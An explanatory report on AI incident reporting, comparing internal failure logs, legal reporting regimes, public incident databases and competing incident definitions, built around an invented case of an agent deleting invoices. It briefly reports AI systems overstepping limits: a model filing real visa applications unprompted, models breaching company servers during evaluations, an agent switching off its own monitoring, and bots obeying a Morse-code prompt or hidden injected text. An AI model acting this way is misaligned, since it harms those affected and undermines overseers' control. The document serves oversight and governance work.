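# AI incident reporting: internal failure logs and formal external reporting regimes

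## How an internal log differs from a reporting regime

AI incident reporting is the practice of telling an outside body that an AI system has caused harm or, on broader definitions, nearly caused it. The idea comes from aviation, nuclear power, medicine and other industries where accidents do serious damage and organisations have long collected reports of failures. The practice is still new for AI, and by November 2025 only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted reporting duties specific to general-purpose AI (systems such as large language models, which people can use for many tasks), according to Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2026).

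An internal failure log is an organisation's record of its own failures, kept under rules it sets and can change. A developer may keep a careful log even if it never reports anything externally. A reporting regime is a set of rules for which events must or may be reported to an outside body, who reports them, by when, and what happens afterwards. A public incident database is a collection of AI incidents that outsiders compile, mostly from news coverage and volunteers' submissions. The same failure can be logged internally, reported under a regime and included in a public database, or it can go unrecorded in all three ways.

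### One failure, recorded twice

In a hypothetical case, an accounting firm is trying out a software company's AI agent for a month. The agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. A clerk asks it to clear out old invoices from a shared drive, and it deletes 4,000 files, including several hundred invoices that clients have not yet paid. The clerk notices the next morning and calls the software company. The firm recovers most of the files from its backup, but about 300 are permanently lost.

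At the software company, an engineer opens an entry in the failure log. She copies in the agent's trace (the step-by-step record of its actions), rates the failure 2 on the company's own four-point severity scale, and records as the cause that the agent had permission to delete files when it only needed to move them. By Friday a colleague has removed the delete permission for every trial customer, and she closes the entry. The entry is useful because other engineers can find it later, and she can be blunt about what went wrong because she expects only colleagues to read it. But the company controls every feature of the entry. A manager can lower the severity, shorten the template, restrict access, or exclude failures during trials from the log, without having to explain the decision to anyone outside the company.

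Suppose an invented law requires developers to report any serious damage their AI systems do to a customer's property to a national authority within 15 days of learning of it. Someone at the company, probably a lawyer, first has to decide whether the loss of 300 invoices is serious damage. If the backup had held everything, the incident would have been a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. The law would not have required a report, but the engineer would have written much the same log entry. The company then uses the authority's form to report what happened and when, which version of the agent was running, and whom the loss affected. It sends the cause some weeks later, once its engineers are sure of it. Only the authority's staff may read the report, though the authority may publish a summary that leaves out the company's name. The authority gives the case a number,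 asks why a trial agent could delete anything, and checks whether the fix reached other customers. It can fine the company for a late notice, and the company can't close the case on its own.

### The parts of a regime

Anyone writing a reporting regime has to decide at least eight things, all of which appear in the invented law or in what the authority did under it. A company can choose to include most of them in its internal log.

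| Part | Internal failure log | Reporting regime | Public incident database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger: the event that starts a report | Whatever company policy lists | An event that the rules define | A news story or a submission |
| Reporter | Any employee the company picks | The party that the rules name | Anyone |
| Recipient | A team inside the company | A designated outside body | The database's editors |
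| Deadline | An internal target, if any | A fixed period | None |
| Content | The company's own template | A prescribed form | Whatever outsiders know |
| Confidentiality | Closed, unless the company publishes | Set by the rules | Open |
| Consequence | Internal, if any | Can include penalties for silence | Publicity |
| Follow-up | Fixes the company chooses | Can include questions, audits or orders | Later edits to the entry |

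The trigger matters most, because a gap there removes cases before anyone outside can look at them. Wei and Heim describe American state laws on data breaches, which Kesari studied in 2023. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies then did not report them even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed the gap, consumer complaints about breaches fell by 13.1%. A trigger can also be too loose, so that the recipient gets too many reports of little use.

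A reporting deadline that starts at detection does not limit how long an incident goes undetected. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes a case in which a model made by Anthropic sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected the incident in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. Such a deadline would not have shortened the first, much longer delay, which only better monitoring inside the company could have reduced.

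*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the report templates of the European Commission, the OECD (an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries) and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. All three templates cover the timeline, the system, the cause and the impact. The Commission asks for a likely cause at first and the definitive one in a final report, whereas the OECD and CSET ask for detailed causal categories from the start. In the invented case, the Commission's approach would suit the company better, because on Wednesday morning the company knows only that the files are gone.

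Outside AI, reporting regimes commonly combine a deadline, a named recipient and a penalty. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, sets a 72-hour limit for notifying a supervisory authority and imposes fines for failing to notify (*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, 2026). The same study collected 105 records on serious incident reporting for AI, of which 27 were provisions that impose or recommend some duty to report and 78 confirmed that no such provision existed. A rule may also go unused, so *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) includes among its criteria for a reporting system whether officials have, since 2024, published records of specific incidents that they received or handled.

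Some internal records are compulsory. The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. These records are raw evidence, closer to the agent's trace than to the engineer's account of what went wrong. According to *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), keeping tamper-evident records does not settle whether an incident is reportable or who is responsible for it, and it does not replace the reporting procedure.

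A good report still depends on a good log, but a badly designed reporting regime could lead engineers to record less, even for their colleagues. Drawing on cybersecurity research, Wei and Heim warn that firms that expect their incident documents to turn up in a lawsuit may deliberately write fewer of them.

### What outsiders can collect

The lost invoices would appear in a public database only if someone disclosed the loss. The AI Incident Database, one of the best known, accepts submissions from the public, and the OECD runs a monitor that looks for incidents in the news. If the accounting firm complained to a journalist, a database editor could record the date, the companies and the loss. But the editor would not have the trace or know about the permission setting, and could not require the software company to disclose either.

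This lack of inside knowledge is the databases' main weakness. Wei and Heim find that the databases often lack the information needed to learn from a failure, and that neither industry nor government supports them; most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society. The databases are also short of money and labour. CSET's explainer for *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024) describes databases that rely mainly on citizens' reports, volunteers for data entry, and irregular donations. Eight of the nine safety-critical industries that Wei and Heim studied had built other reporting systems besides independent databases.

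Unlike a private log or a regime based on self-reporting, an independent database can include failures that the company behind the product chose not to record or report. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) notes that voluntary initiatives currently do most of the reporting, and proposes that governments support independent databases, partly to cross-check industry reports. A press story with no matching report at the authority would be a reason to ask questions.

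### Sharing, reporting and response

Developers also tell one another about failures, which is different from both internal logging and formal external reporting. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In May 2026 it published an issue brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, to distinguish three activities that people often confuse.

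Information sharing is a continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, and no particular event has to trigger it. In the invented case, the software company might warn other developers that its agent tends to read "clear out" as "delete". Incident reporting is a formal, one-way notice to a designated authority after an event that meets set criteria, and a law or agreement usually requires it. Incident response means containing the damage and recovering from it, which here includes cutting off the agent's access, restoring the backup and calling the customer. Response starts immediately and may be over before the report is due.

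The Frontier Model Forum argues that confusing these activities causes practical problems. Companies would share less if warning other developers could trigger a duty to report. If a deadline assumes that the root-cause analysis (the inquiry into the technical and organisational causes of a failure) is already complete, the authority gets unreliable reports. Receiving reports also does not give an authority the staff to act on them. These are fair points, but the Forum is an interested party because its members are among the companies that would have to file the reports. By its own account, it also runs a voluntary sharing scheme and takes no part in mandatory reporting.

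Wei and Heim had already drawn a similar distinction in the longer version of their paper, so it doesn't depend on the Forum's interests. They treat sharing as many-to-many and possibly informal, while reporting is formal and goes from one party to one recipient that oversees that party. They add disclosure, in which one party informs many, as when the software company publishes a blog post about the invoices. The post may reach far more people than a report would, but the company chooses its timing and wording.

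### Seven choices for the designer

Wei and Heim built their framework from the literature on incident reporting and tried it on systems in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals and other American industries. It has seven dimensions:

- Policy goal: learning from failures so that they don't recur, or holding someone to account for them.
- Actors: who submits reports and who receives them.
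- Type of incident: safety, rights or security.
- Level of risk materialisation: how close things came to harm, from a hazard (a dangerous condition in the system) through a hazardous situation (that condition in a setting where it could do damage) and a near miss to actual harm.
- Enforcement: voluntary, or mandatory by law.
- Anonymity: whether everyone who sees the report knows who sent it, only some trusted parties do, or nobody does.
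- Post-reporting actions: sharing with trusted parties, disclosure to the public or those affected, an audit, or regulatory action such as a fine.

The framework leaves out operational details such as deadlines and forms. It mainly adds a goal to the eight parts above, and that goal constrains nearly everything else. For example, a voluntary system meant for learning will get few reports if the recipient can fine the people who send them. Wei and Heim found that few systems pursue both learning and accountability, and suggest that a government wanting both may need to build separate systems.

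Proposals for AI incident reporting have often skipped these choices. Wei and Heim checked 30 articles from the AI literature against their framework, and only three covered all seven dimensions. Twenty-one left out anonymity, and 18 did not address whether reporting would be mandatory. Thirteen did not make clear who would send the reports, who would receive them, or both.

### Who knows what

Deciding who should report an incident is hard because several parties each know part of what happened. In the invented case, the software company is the developer, which made the agent and can read its trace. The accounting firm is the deployer, which put the agent to work and decided which drive to connect. The clerk is the user, who knows what she meant by "clear out". The clients whose invoices vanished are affected third parties, who may never have heard that an AI agent was handling their papers.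 The authority learns of the incident only when one of these parties reports it.

The developer's own monitoring won't necessarily catch the failure first. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis by Yan and colleagues of incidents in generative AI cloud services, where people, and not automated monitors, had reported 38.3% of the cases. A rule that puts the duty on the developer alone therefore works only if customers and users have some way of reaching the developer. The division of labour remains unsettled even among specialists. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology on a meeting of more than 400 participants, lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the matters still to clarify. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the US government's current term for advanced AI.)

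### Safety, rights and security

The type of incident affects who should hear about it. Wei and Heim define a safety incident as one in which a system harms, or could have harmed, people, property or the environment outside it. The deleted invoices were a safety incident. If the accounting firm had used the agent to screen job applicants, and it had marked down everyone with a foreign surname, that would have been a rights incident: a violation of someone's legal, civil or human rights, possibly without any damage that a traditional accident form would record. In a security incident, an outsider exploits a weakness in the system itself. For example, someone might send the firm an invoice with hidden text instructing any AI agent that reads it to delete the folder.

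*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of NIST workshop slides, distinguishes attacks on an AI system, where the AI is the object, from harm caused by its use or malfunction, where the AI is the subject. Deliberate misuse belongs in the second group, so a criminal who gets a model's help with a weapon has not caused a cybersecurity incident, provided the model's own security is intact. The guidance for developers in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026) uses a narrower category, the control incident. It covers significant actions that breach the operator's limits and that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take. The deletion would not qualify if the agent was following an attacker's hidden text in the invoice. Without the hidden text, the case is arguable, since the clerk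 did ask the agent to clear out files.

One event can belong to more than one type. If the hidden text works, the firm has suffered an attack and its clients have lost their invoices. This complicates reporting because the details need different handling. Wei and Heim note that spreading information about security weaknesses carries risks, while spreading information about safety hazards is critical to learning. An authority that published the exact wording of the hidden text would give it to other attackers, but it could share the advice not to give a trial agent permission to delete files with everyone.

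## What counts as an AI incident

As of July 2025, there was no consensus definition of an AI incident, according to Wei and Heim. Most people would count the loss of 300 invoices as one, but they might disagree with each other if the backup had saved every file, or if an engineer had noticed the delete permission before the trial began. The definitions now in use also give different answers in such cases.

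### Four definitions

The AI Incident Database started in 2018 as a spreadsheet of cases that needed a collective name. According to its slides for a NIST workshop (AI Incident Database, 2026), the project chose "incident" because "accident", "failure" and "malfunction" would have left out intentional harm, such as a scam that uses a cloned voice, and because "vulnerability", "threat" and "hazard" don't describe events.

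Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, define an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and in which an AI system "is implicated". "Alleged" means that the editors record what public sources claim, without ruling on whether it is true. To decide whether a system is implicated, they ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. The harm must also be more than an ordinary inconvenience, so a chatbot outage that only annoys people doesn't qualify. The editors classify a danger that has not yet produced an event as an "issue" instead.

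The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is another public collection. Sidhu and colleagues quote its definition of an incident: "a sudden known or unknown event that becomes public", amounts to "a disruption, loss, emergency, or crisis", and "causes or potentially causes harm". The harm clause seems to be recent, since *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) quotes a version without it. The other conditions are unusual. Because the event must become public, the deletion that the engineer logged would not be an incident until somebody outside heard of it. A hiring tool that marks down the same kind of applicant for years also fits badly, since the event must be sudden.

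The OECD's definition requires actual harm. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, based their classification on a review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and legal instruments. They define an AI incident as an event, a circumstance or a series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of AI leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these harms:

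- injury or damage to people's health, including their mental health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment, which includes financial loss.

"Use" includes deliberate misuse, and "development" covers harm before release, such as when a company infringes copyright by training on protected material. The OECD calls an event an AI hazard if it "could plausibly lead to" one of these harms but has not. Incidents and hazards are classed as "serious" when the actual or potential harm is death or something comparably grave. The most severe category is the AI disaster, a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope.

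The newest definition, of a control incident, covers only AI agents and doesn't mention harm. Under voluntary guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, a control incident occurs when an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise "explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures" that the operator uses to define the task or ensure human oversight. A control near miss is an occurrence that stopped short of this but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of it. The full terms are "SI control incident" and "SI control near-miss", where SI stands for "super intelligence". The guidance defines an SI agent as a system that acts autonomously towards a goal, typically a generative model with tools, and the definition includes no measure of intelligence. An unauthorised payment or machine movement could be a control incident, even if no hacking is involved.

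### From hazard to harm

Wei and Heim's chain from hazard to harm has four stages. In the invoice case, the delete permission was the hazard, and it became a hazardous situation when the accounting firm connected the agent to its shared drive. The deletion was a harm event because the firm permanently lost 300 invoices. With a complete backup, it would have been a near miss.

The definitions differ on which stages of this chain count as incidents. Wei and Heim call the first two stages issues or flaws and the last two incidents. The OECD counts only the last stage, actual harm, as an incident and classifies near misses as hazards. An OECD hazard is therefore much broader than a hazard in Wei and Heim's chain. It could be a careless permission setting or a robot arm that narrowly missed someone's head.

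The AI Incident Database counts only some near misses. Atherton and McGregor count an event as a near harm only if something independent of the AI system prevented the damage. A robot that moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power has caused a near-harm event, but one that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually has not, because its built-in safeguard worked as designed.

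This rule is hard to apply because the same guide defines an AI system broadly enough to include human operators and organisational workflows. The accounting firm's backup probably counts as independent, since the firm would have run it with or without the agent. But if the software company had given the agent a recycle bin that kept deleted files for a month, the firm could have recovered everything, and the deletion would probably not have counted as an incident in the database.

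Because AIAAIC's definition includes the phrase "potentially causes harm", it covers near misses that become public and involve some disruption, loss, emergency or crisis. The definition excludes hazards that have not led to any event.

The federal guidance classifies events by how close the agent came to the operator's limits, rather than by their place on the chain from hazard to harm. If an agent leaves its test environment and looks around a stranger's server without changing anything, that is a full control incident under the guidance, although it may be no more than a near miss on Wei and Heim's chain.

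### Hard cases

The table applies the wording of each definition to five cases. Some of the answers are arguable.

| Case | AI Incident Database | AIAAIC | OECD | NIST, NSA and CISA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher finds a flaw before anyone is hurt | No, an issue | No | No, a hazard | No |
| A user tricks a model into causing a loss | Yes | Yes, once public | Yes | No |
| A model crosses a limit unprompted | If harm or near harm follows | If public and disruptive | If harm follows | Yes, if significant |
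| A small harm reaches a million users | If editors can trace it to a specific deployment | If sudden and public | Yes | No, unless an agent broke a limit |
| An agent breaches a limit with no outside effect | Usually no | Usually no | Usually no, a hazard | Yes, if significant |

Researchers have found that small changes to street signs can fool machine learning systems. The AI Incident Database's editors ruled that a news story about this flaw did not describe an incident because nobody had yet exploited it. It would be an incident if someone altered a sign on a real road and caused a self-driving car to hit a cyclist. Even a failed attack can count as near harm if it put a real target in danger, though Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to treat every blocked probe as near harm.

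The OECD would call the same flaw a hazard, but the word "plausibly" in its definition can be read very broadly. The OECD's monitor classed a news article mainly about lobbying and policy deliberations as a hazard. The explanation, written by AI, was that the article involved plausible security risks to AI infrastructure. Under the federal guidance, a purely theoretical flaw is probably not even a control near miss, which requires some kind of occurrence.

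The definitions differ most on cases where someone tricks a model. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists a case from May 2026 in which a user of the social network X reportedly sent a prompt in Morse code to a trading bot linked to Grok, a chatbot made by xAI. The bot transferred $200,000 in tokens. This counts as an incident for the AI Incident Database and under the OECD's definition, which includes misuse and financial loss. It is not a control incident, because an adversary directed the action.

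The two definitions also give opposite answers in a case that Hoefer describes. Anthropic was testing a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there, though nobody had told it to. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August 2026. Hoefer thinks the case looks a lot like a control incident. But the department processed none of the applications and said that its systems were never compromised, so it is hard to name a harm that would meet the OECD's definition.

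It is useful to separate models that were tricked from models that acted unprompted, because they need different fixes. A company whose bot followed a stranger's instructions in Morse code needs better defences against strangers, while one whose model went looking for a live government form has to examine the model's training and the limits around it.

But it can be hard to establish that an action was uninstructed. NIST, NSA and CISA treat an action as instructed if it follows an attacker's hidden text or results from a backdoor deliberately planted in the model. Investigators therefore have to check everything the agent read. They might open a case as a control incident and days later find a line of hidden text that makes it an attack. Some events are also both. If an agent breaks into another company's system without instruction, that is a control incident for its operator and a cybersecurity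 incident for the victim.

Suppose a tax chatbot makes an arithmetic error that costs each of a million users two dollars. Few people would complain about two dollars, but the total loss is $2 million. The OECD sets no minimum loss for an ordinary incident, so this error counts as one. Perset and Aranda chose the words "series of events" to allow for small incidents that add up to a serious one.

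The AI Incident Database's editors would want evidence of a specific deployment and traceable transactions. If a study reported only a statistical pattern, they would file it as an issue. They have accepted widespread harms when the evidence was specific. For example, the database lists the reported wrongful banning of more than 8,000 users by Discord's automated moderation system as a single incident. For AIAAIC, an error introduced by a software update on a particular day might be sudden enough to count as an incident, but one present from the start might not. The chatbot broke none of its operator's limits, so there was no control incident.

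These diffuse harms are one of the main arguments for a broad definition, because a threshold applied to each event separately would miss them. According to Sidhu and colleagues, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) makes the point that harms that look insignificant individually can become severe in aggregate.

The last case is an agent that breaches a limit without affecting anyone outside. For example, it might switch off its own monitoring for ten minutes during a test, then finish the task. NIST, NSA and CISA say that a control incident need not affect an external party and can happen during development or evaluation. The only doubt is whether the action was "significant", which the guidance doesn't define. It also leaves severity scores to future work.

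Under the OECD's definition, the switched-off monitor is a hazard at most. AIAAIC would leave it out unless it became public and caused some disruption. Atherton and McGregor normally exclude errors that stay inside testing, but the *AI agent systems* page of their AI Incident Database lists an OpenAI research agent that reportedly compromised one of the company's own chip-design servers during an evaluation. The page names OpenAI as a harmed party, so editors can include an internal breach by treating the developer as the victim. The OECD's wording could allow the same approach, since it includes harm to organisations.

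### One incident or many

People who agree on a definition can still disagree about the number of incidents. Suppose the delete permission causes losses at three of the software company's trial customers, and at each the agent deletes files on two separate days. That is one fault, three victims and six deletions, and any of these could be the number of incidents. If the company counted faults last year and counts deletions this year, its figures will show a sixfold rise even if the agent hasn't changed.

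Sidhu and colleagues list what counts as an AI incident among the field's open problems. They ask when an incident begins and ends, whether repeats of the same failure are one incident or many, and how to count harm that one model causes across many people or deployments.

Under its working rules, the AI Incident Database counts events, so it adds a later lawsuit or regulator's finding about the same event to the existing record as another report. If the same system fails again with similar causes and harms, the database treats the new event as a distinct incident, called a "variant". A coordinated campaign can be one incident, but an episode within it may also get its own record if it has, for example, its own date, victim or consequence.

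These rules leave editors a lot of discretion. The database has separate records for three breaches of real companies' systems by Anthropic models during cybersecurity evaluations, but a single record for the reported access of Google's Gemini to three companies' systems, also during an evaluation. This may be partly because the Google record rests on one report and each Anthropic record on 16. The OECD's monitor has a September 2026 entry that covers breaches by both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems. Ranking companies by their number of records would therefore measure editorial choices as well as failures. Atherton and McGregor warn against using the counts to compare safety without a measure of how widely people use each system.

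It is also unclear when an incident starts and ends. The 20 visa applications could count as one incident that lasted from May to August, as two (one for each burst of activity), or as 20 (one for each submission). Sidhu and colleagues point out that the European Commission's report template has fields for a start date, an end date and a date of detection but doesn't define them. The end date could be the day the developer fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. If a faulty credit-scoring system wrongly rejects someone for a mortgage, the developer may fix the fault within a week, but the applicant may have to keep renting for years.

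The AI Incident Database dates an incident by the harmful event, or by the first known harm if the episode was long. When neither date is known, editors use the date of a lawsuit or the first public report. The date in a record may therefore be when the harm occurred, when a lawsuit was filed, or when the incident was first reported.

### Definitions in research and in law

Researchers can work with several definitions of an incident. A researcher who disagrees with the database's count can merge the three Anthropic records, reclassify the near misses, and publish both sets of results. The data will be harder to compare, but readers can see what was done. Sidhu and colleagues think competing classification schemes may be useful because researchers can use each one to answer a different question about the same event.

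They see differing legal definitions as a source of real friction, because a legal definition fixes what people are obliged to do. A company must either file a report or not, so it has to settle on one reading, and how it counts incidents can decide the outcome. Under the invented law from the invoice case, which sets a 15-day deadline for reporting serious damage, the company may have to report the six deletions if they count as one incident, and the 15 days may have started with the first deletion. If they count as six incidents, each could be too small to report, and the authority would never hear about any of them.

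Some wording that suits a database would work badly in a statute. A law that applied to every "alleged" harm would oblige companies to report accusations they knew to be false. If it covered only events that had become public, it would miss the failures that a reporting duty is supposed to reveal. "Significant" actions and "implicit" policies work as terms in voluntary guidance, but lawyers will argue over both once violations carry fines.

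Legislators have mostly responded by defining a narrower category. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the EU AI Act and the laws in California and New York each define a grave type of event that companies must report, but none defines the general term "incident". Perset and Aranda expected some variation and left each jurisdiction to decide what counts as serious and which incidents and hazards to cover. This makes the OECD's terms easier for governments to adopt, but the same event may still be reportable in one country and not in another. A developer that operates in both needs a log detailed enough to check each event against both definitions, because it may not be able to reconstruct unrecorded details later.

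## How developers record their own failures

The simplest internal failure log is a list. A three-person research project that tests language models might keep a shared document with a line for each mistake, giving the date, what went wrong ("scored 40 answers against the wrong key"), and what the team changed afterwards. Some organisations publish theirs. GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, has a page on its website about its mistakes. A list like this takes little effort and works well as long as everyone knows the background to each entry.

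In a large company, the person who notices a failure often can't fix it and may never have met the person who can, so the log needs more structure. For each failure, Microsoft's incident database holds a description, the root cause, the steps that stopped it, a severity tag and the discussion among the engineers on call. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) collected hundreds of thousands of records from this database on generative AI alone, dating from June 2020 to February 2024, for *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*.

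### From the alarm to the final check

Security teams have long worked from a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. In an abstract that NIST (2026) published for its May workshop, Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services argues that each phase needs rethinking when the target is a model or an autonomous agent. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) replaced NIST's general guidance of 2012, and NIST already plans another update. Handling a single failure involves seven steps: detecting it, triaging it, assigning a severity level, gathering evidence, analyzing the root cause, taking corrective action and checking that the action worked.

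Detection often starts with a monitor, a program that raises an alert when some measurement crosses a threshold. One of Microsoft's monitors opens a high-severity incident if more than 4% of a service's calls fail within an hour. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the monitor attached a count of the error messages, one of which revealed the cause, an application's expired secret keys. A chatbot that gives fluent but wrong answers would not trigger this kind of alert. According to Sidhu and colleagues, AI companies therefore add several layers of checks. They screen the model's inputs and outputs with fast filters, re-examine flagged conversations with slower classifiers, and periodically review stored logs for failures that the filters can miss.

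Triage means deciding whether an alert is real and which team should deal with it. Chen and colleagues found that 11.0% of monitors' alerts about Microsoft's generative AI services were false alarms, compared with 3.8% for its other cloud services. Among generative AI incidents, 9.3% of those caught by monitors went to the wrong team first, compared with 14.3% of those reported by people, partly because monitors put the name of the failing service in the incident's title.

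The severity level determines how urgently people respond. Microsoft rates incidents as high, medium or low, and its low-severity incidents took the longest to resolve because teams left them open. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the AI industry has no standard classification, so a "2" at one company may be a "3" at another.

The engineer then has to save the evidence before it disappears. Sidhu and colleagues divide it into technical context, such as the user's instructions, the agent's actions and any change in its permissions, and organisational context, such as who approved the design and which risks the company had accepted. Both can be hard to keep. Investigators may not be able to trace what happened using the memory systems of current agents, particularly when several agents work together. Storing users' conversations also raises privacy problems, even if the company removes the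 users' names.

Root-cause analysis is difficult because one symptom can have many causes. If a model produces gibberish, the reason may be a faulty chip, a wrong setting, a bug or a customer's misuse. The analysis should also continue past the immediate cause. In the invoice case, the agent deleted files because it had permission to, but investigators still need to find out why a trial agent had that permission.

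Corrective action includes fixing the cause of an incident as well as stopping the damage. In Chen and colleagues' sample of severe incidents, bugs in the code caused 21.5%, but engineers ended only 7.6% by fixing code. They ended 22.4% with improvised measures and 15.2% by going back to an earlier version, and 19.7% ended on their own. Engineers on call have good reason to prefer a quick remedy while customers are waiting. But a quick remedy may leave the bug in place, so a good log lists the permanent fix as a separate task with an owner and a date.

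The last step is to test the fix. The engineer in the invoice case closed her entry on the Friday because a colleague had removed the delete permission, but nobody had tested whether the agent could still delete files.

### Blameless postmortems

Software companies usually write up a serious failure in a postmortem, an account of what happened, why, and what will change. In 2012 John Allspaw, who ran technical operations at the online marketplace Etsy, published an essay that popularized the "blameless" postmortem. Drawing on safety research from fields such as aviation and medicine, he argued that engineers who expect punishment leave out details, so managers lose sight of how people really do the work and the same failure happens again. Etsy therefore let engineers whose actions had contributed to an outage explain what they did, saw, expected and assumed without fear of punishment.

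Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) spread the practice further. It advises teams to agree in advance which events require a postmortem. Its examples include any data loss and any monitoring failure that left people to discover the problem themselves. The lost invoices would meet both criteria.

A blameless postmortem still identifies causes, and the criticism can be harsh. Where an ordinary report might say that an engineer forgot to change the permissions, a blameless one would say that the company copies permissions from its test setup and has no step for reviewing them. That wording is more useful because the next engineer could forget too. The practice is now routine in security work. *Incident Response* (Aurelius and Vitruvius, 2026), a draft template for security teams, lists a blameless review and a root-cause analysis in the final phase. FedRAMP's *Incident Response*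 (2026), part of the US government's security rules for cloud services, calls for after-action reports and for companies to keep applying the lessons to their work.

### One complete entry

Suppose the software company in the invoice case keeps every entry open until someone who did not make the fix has tested it. Two weeks after the deletion, the entry might look like this. The last two columns show what an outside authority would need and why the company might hesitate to share it.

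| Field | The engineer's entry | Would an authority need it? | Why the company might hesitate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times | Deletion Tuesday 16:12; customer called Wednesday 08:50; we cut off access at 09:05 | Yes | The agent kept its access for almost 17 hours |
| Detection | Customer's phone call; no alert | Yes | Nobody was monitoring for mass deletions |
| System | Trial version 0.9; could read, move and delete files | Yes | Little reason |
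| Instruction | The clerk's exact words | Yes | The words belong to a customer |
| Events | Agent listed the drive, judged 4,000 files to be old and deleted them in six minutes | Yes | Little reason |
| Harm | About 300 invoices permanently lost; affects the firm and its clients | Yes | The figure could support a claim for damages |
| Severity | 2 of 4, where 1 is the worst | Only with the scale attached | The authority might rate it higher |
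| Evidence | Full trace, permission settings, notes of the call | On request | The trace includes clients' names and the agent's confidential instructions |
| Causes | Agent took "clear out" to mean delete. We copied its permissions from our test setup and nobody reviewed them | Yes, once confirmed | The second sentence reads like an admission of negligence |
| Corrective actions | Remove delete permission for all trial customers (done Friday). Ask before changing more than 50 files (due next week) | Yes | One weakness is still open |
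| Check | Monday: deletion failed on 11 of 12 trial accounts. The twelfth had an older setup; fixed Tuesday | Yes | The first fix missed a customer |

Most of a formal report could come straight from an entry like this. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires a report on a serious incident to cover the timeline, the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the model's involvement, the corrective actions and the root cause.

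An authority would also need some facts that the engineer had no reason to write down, including whether the event meets the legal trigger for reporting, how many other customers use the same version, and whether anyone has told the firm's clients. It would have much less use for the engineers' discussion of the failure, where they are likely to be most candid.

Some of the company's reasons for hesitating are better than others. Removing clients' names from the trace before sending it protects people who had no part in the failure, and keeping an unfixed weakness confidential protects other customers. The 17 hours are embarrassing, but they are also what an authority would most need to know about the company's monitoring.

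### Who notices first

In the invoice case, a customer noticed the failure before the company did. Chen and colleagues found that this was common at Microsoft, and their study is the source of the 38.3% figure for generative AI incidents reported by people. They took every resolved or mitigated incident during the study period that the database linked to a generative AI service, such as Azure OpenAI, and added others with words like "GPT" or "LLM" in the title. For comparison, they drew an equal number of incidents from Microsoft's other cloud services. Engineers and customers reported only 13.7% of these, and monitors detected the rest.

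The researchers studied symptoms and causes in a smaller set of high-severity incidents that had a detailed root-cause analysis. Two of the researchers labelled the records independently and agreed very closely, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.9 (1 is perfect agreement).

The researchers give two main explanations for the gap in detection. Almost half of the generative AI services (45.9%) were still in development or preview. Engineers had also adapted many of the monitors from other kinds of cloud service, and the monitors were less varied. There were about 26 different monitors for every 100 incidents that monitors caught, compared with 74 elsewhere. Both problems could shrink as the services mature. The incidents also took longer to bring under control, averaging 1.12 units of time compared with 0.65 elsewhere. Microsoft did not allow the researchers to publish the real durations or the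 number of incidents.

Most of the severe incidents behind the 38.3% figure were ordinary service problems, so it doesn't measure how often people catch an AI system misbehaving. Slow or failing services made up 49.8% of the incidents and failed deployments 35.7%. Only 14.5% involved invalid output, such as poor answers or a broken content filter. Users often report such cases, so monitors may miss a larger share of bad output than of outages, but the paper gives no separate figure. The data come from one company and end in February 2024, before the AI agent breaches of 2026. The database also excludes failures that neither people nor monitors noticed, so 38.3% is a share of detected incidents only.

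### The ten federal practices

The voluntary guidance that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026 covers most of the same steps. It is mainly for organisations that train or test agents on long tasks with little human supervision. gHale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, notes a particular concern with models that developers have not yet released or that have reduced safeguards. The ten practices fall into five stages:

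- Prepare: (1) put technical limits on the agent; (2) get the organisation and its staff ready to respond.
- Detect: (3) watch for unexpected activity; (4) test the monitors and keep them secure.
- Respond: (5) gather, keep and study the evidence; (6) contain the agent's unwanted actions and stop them.
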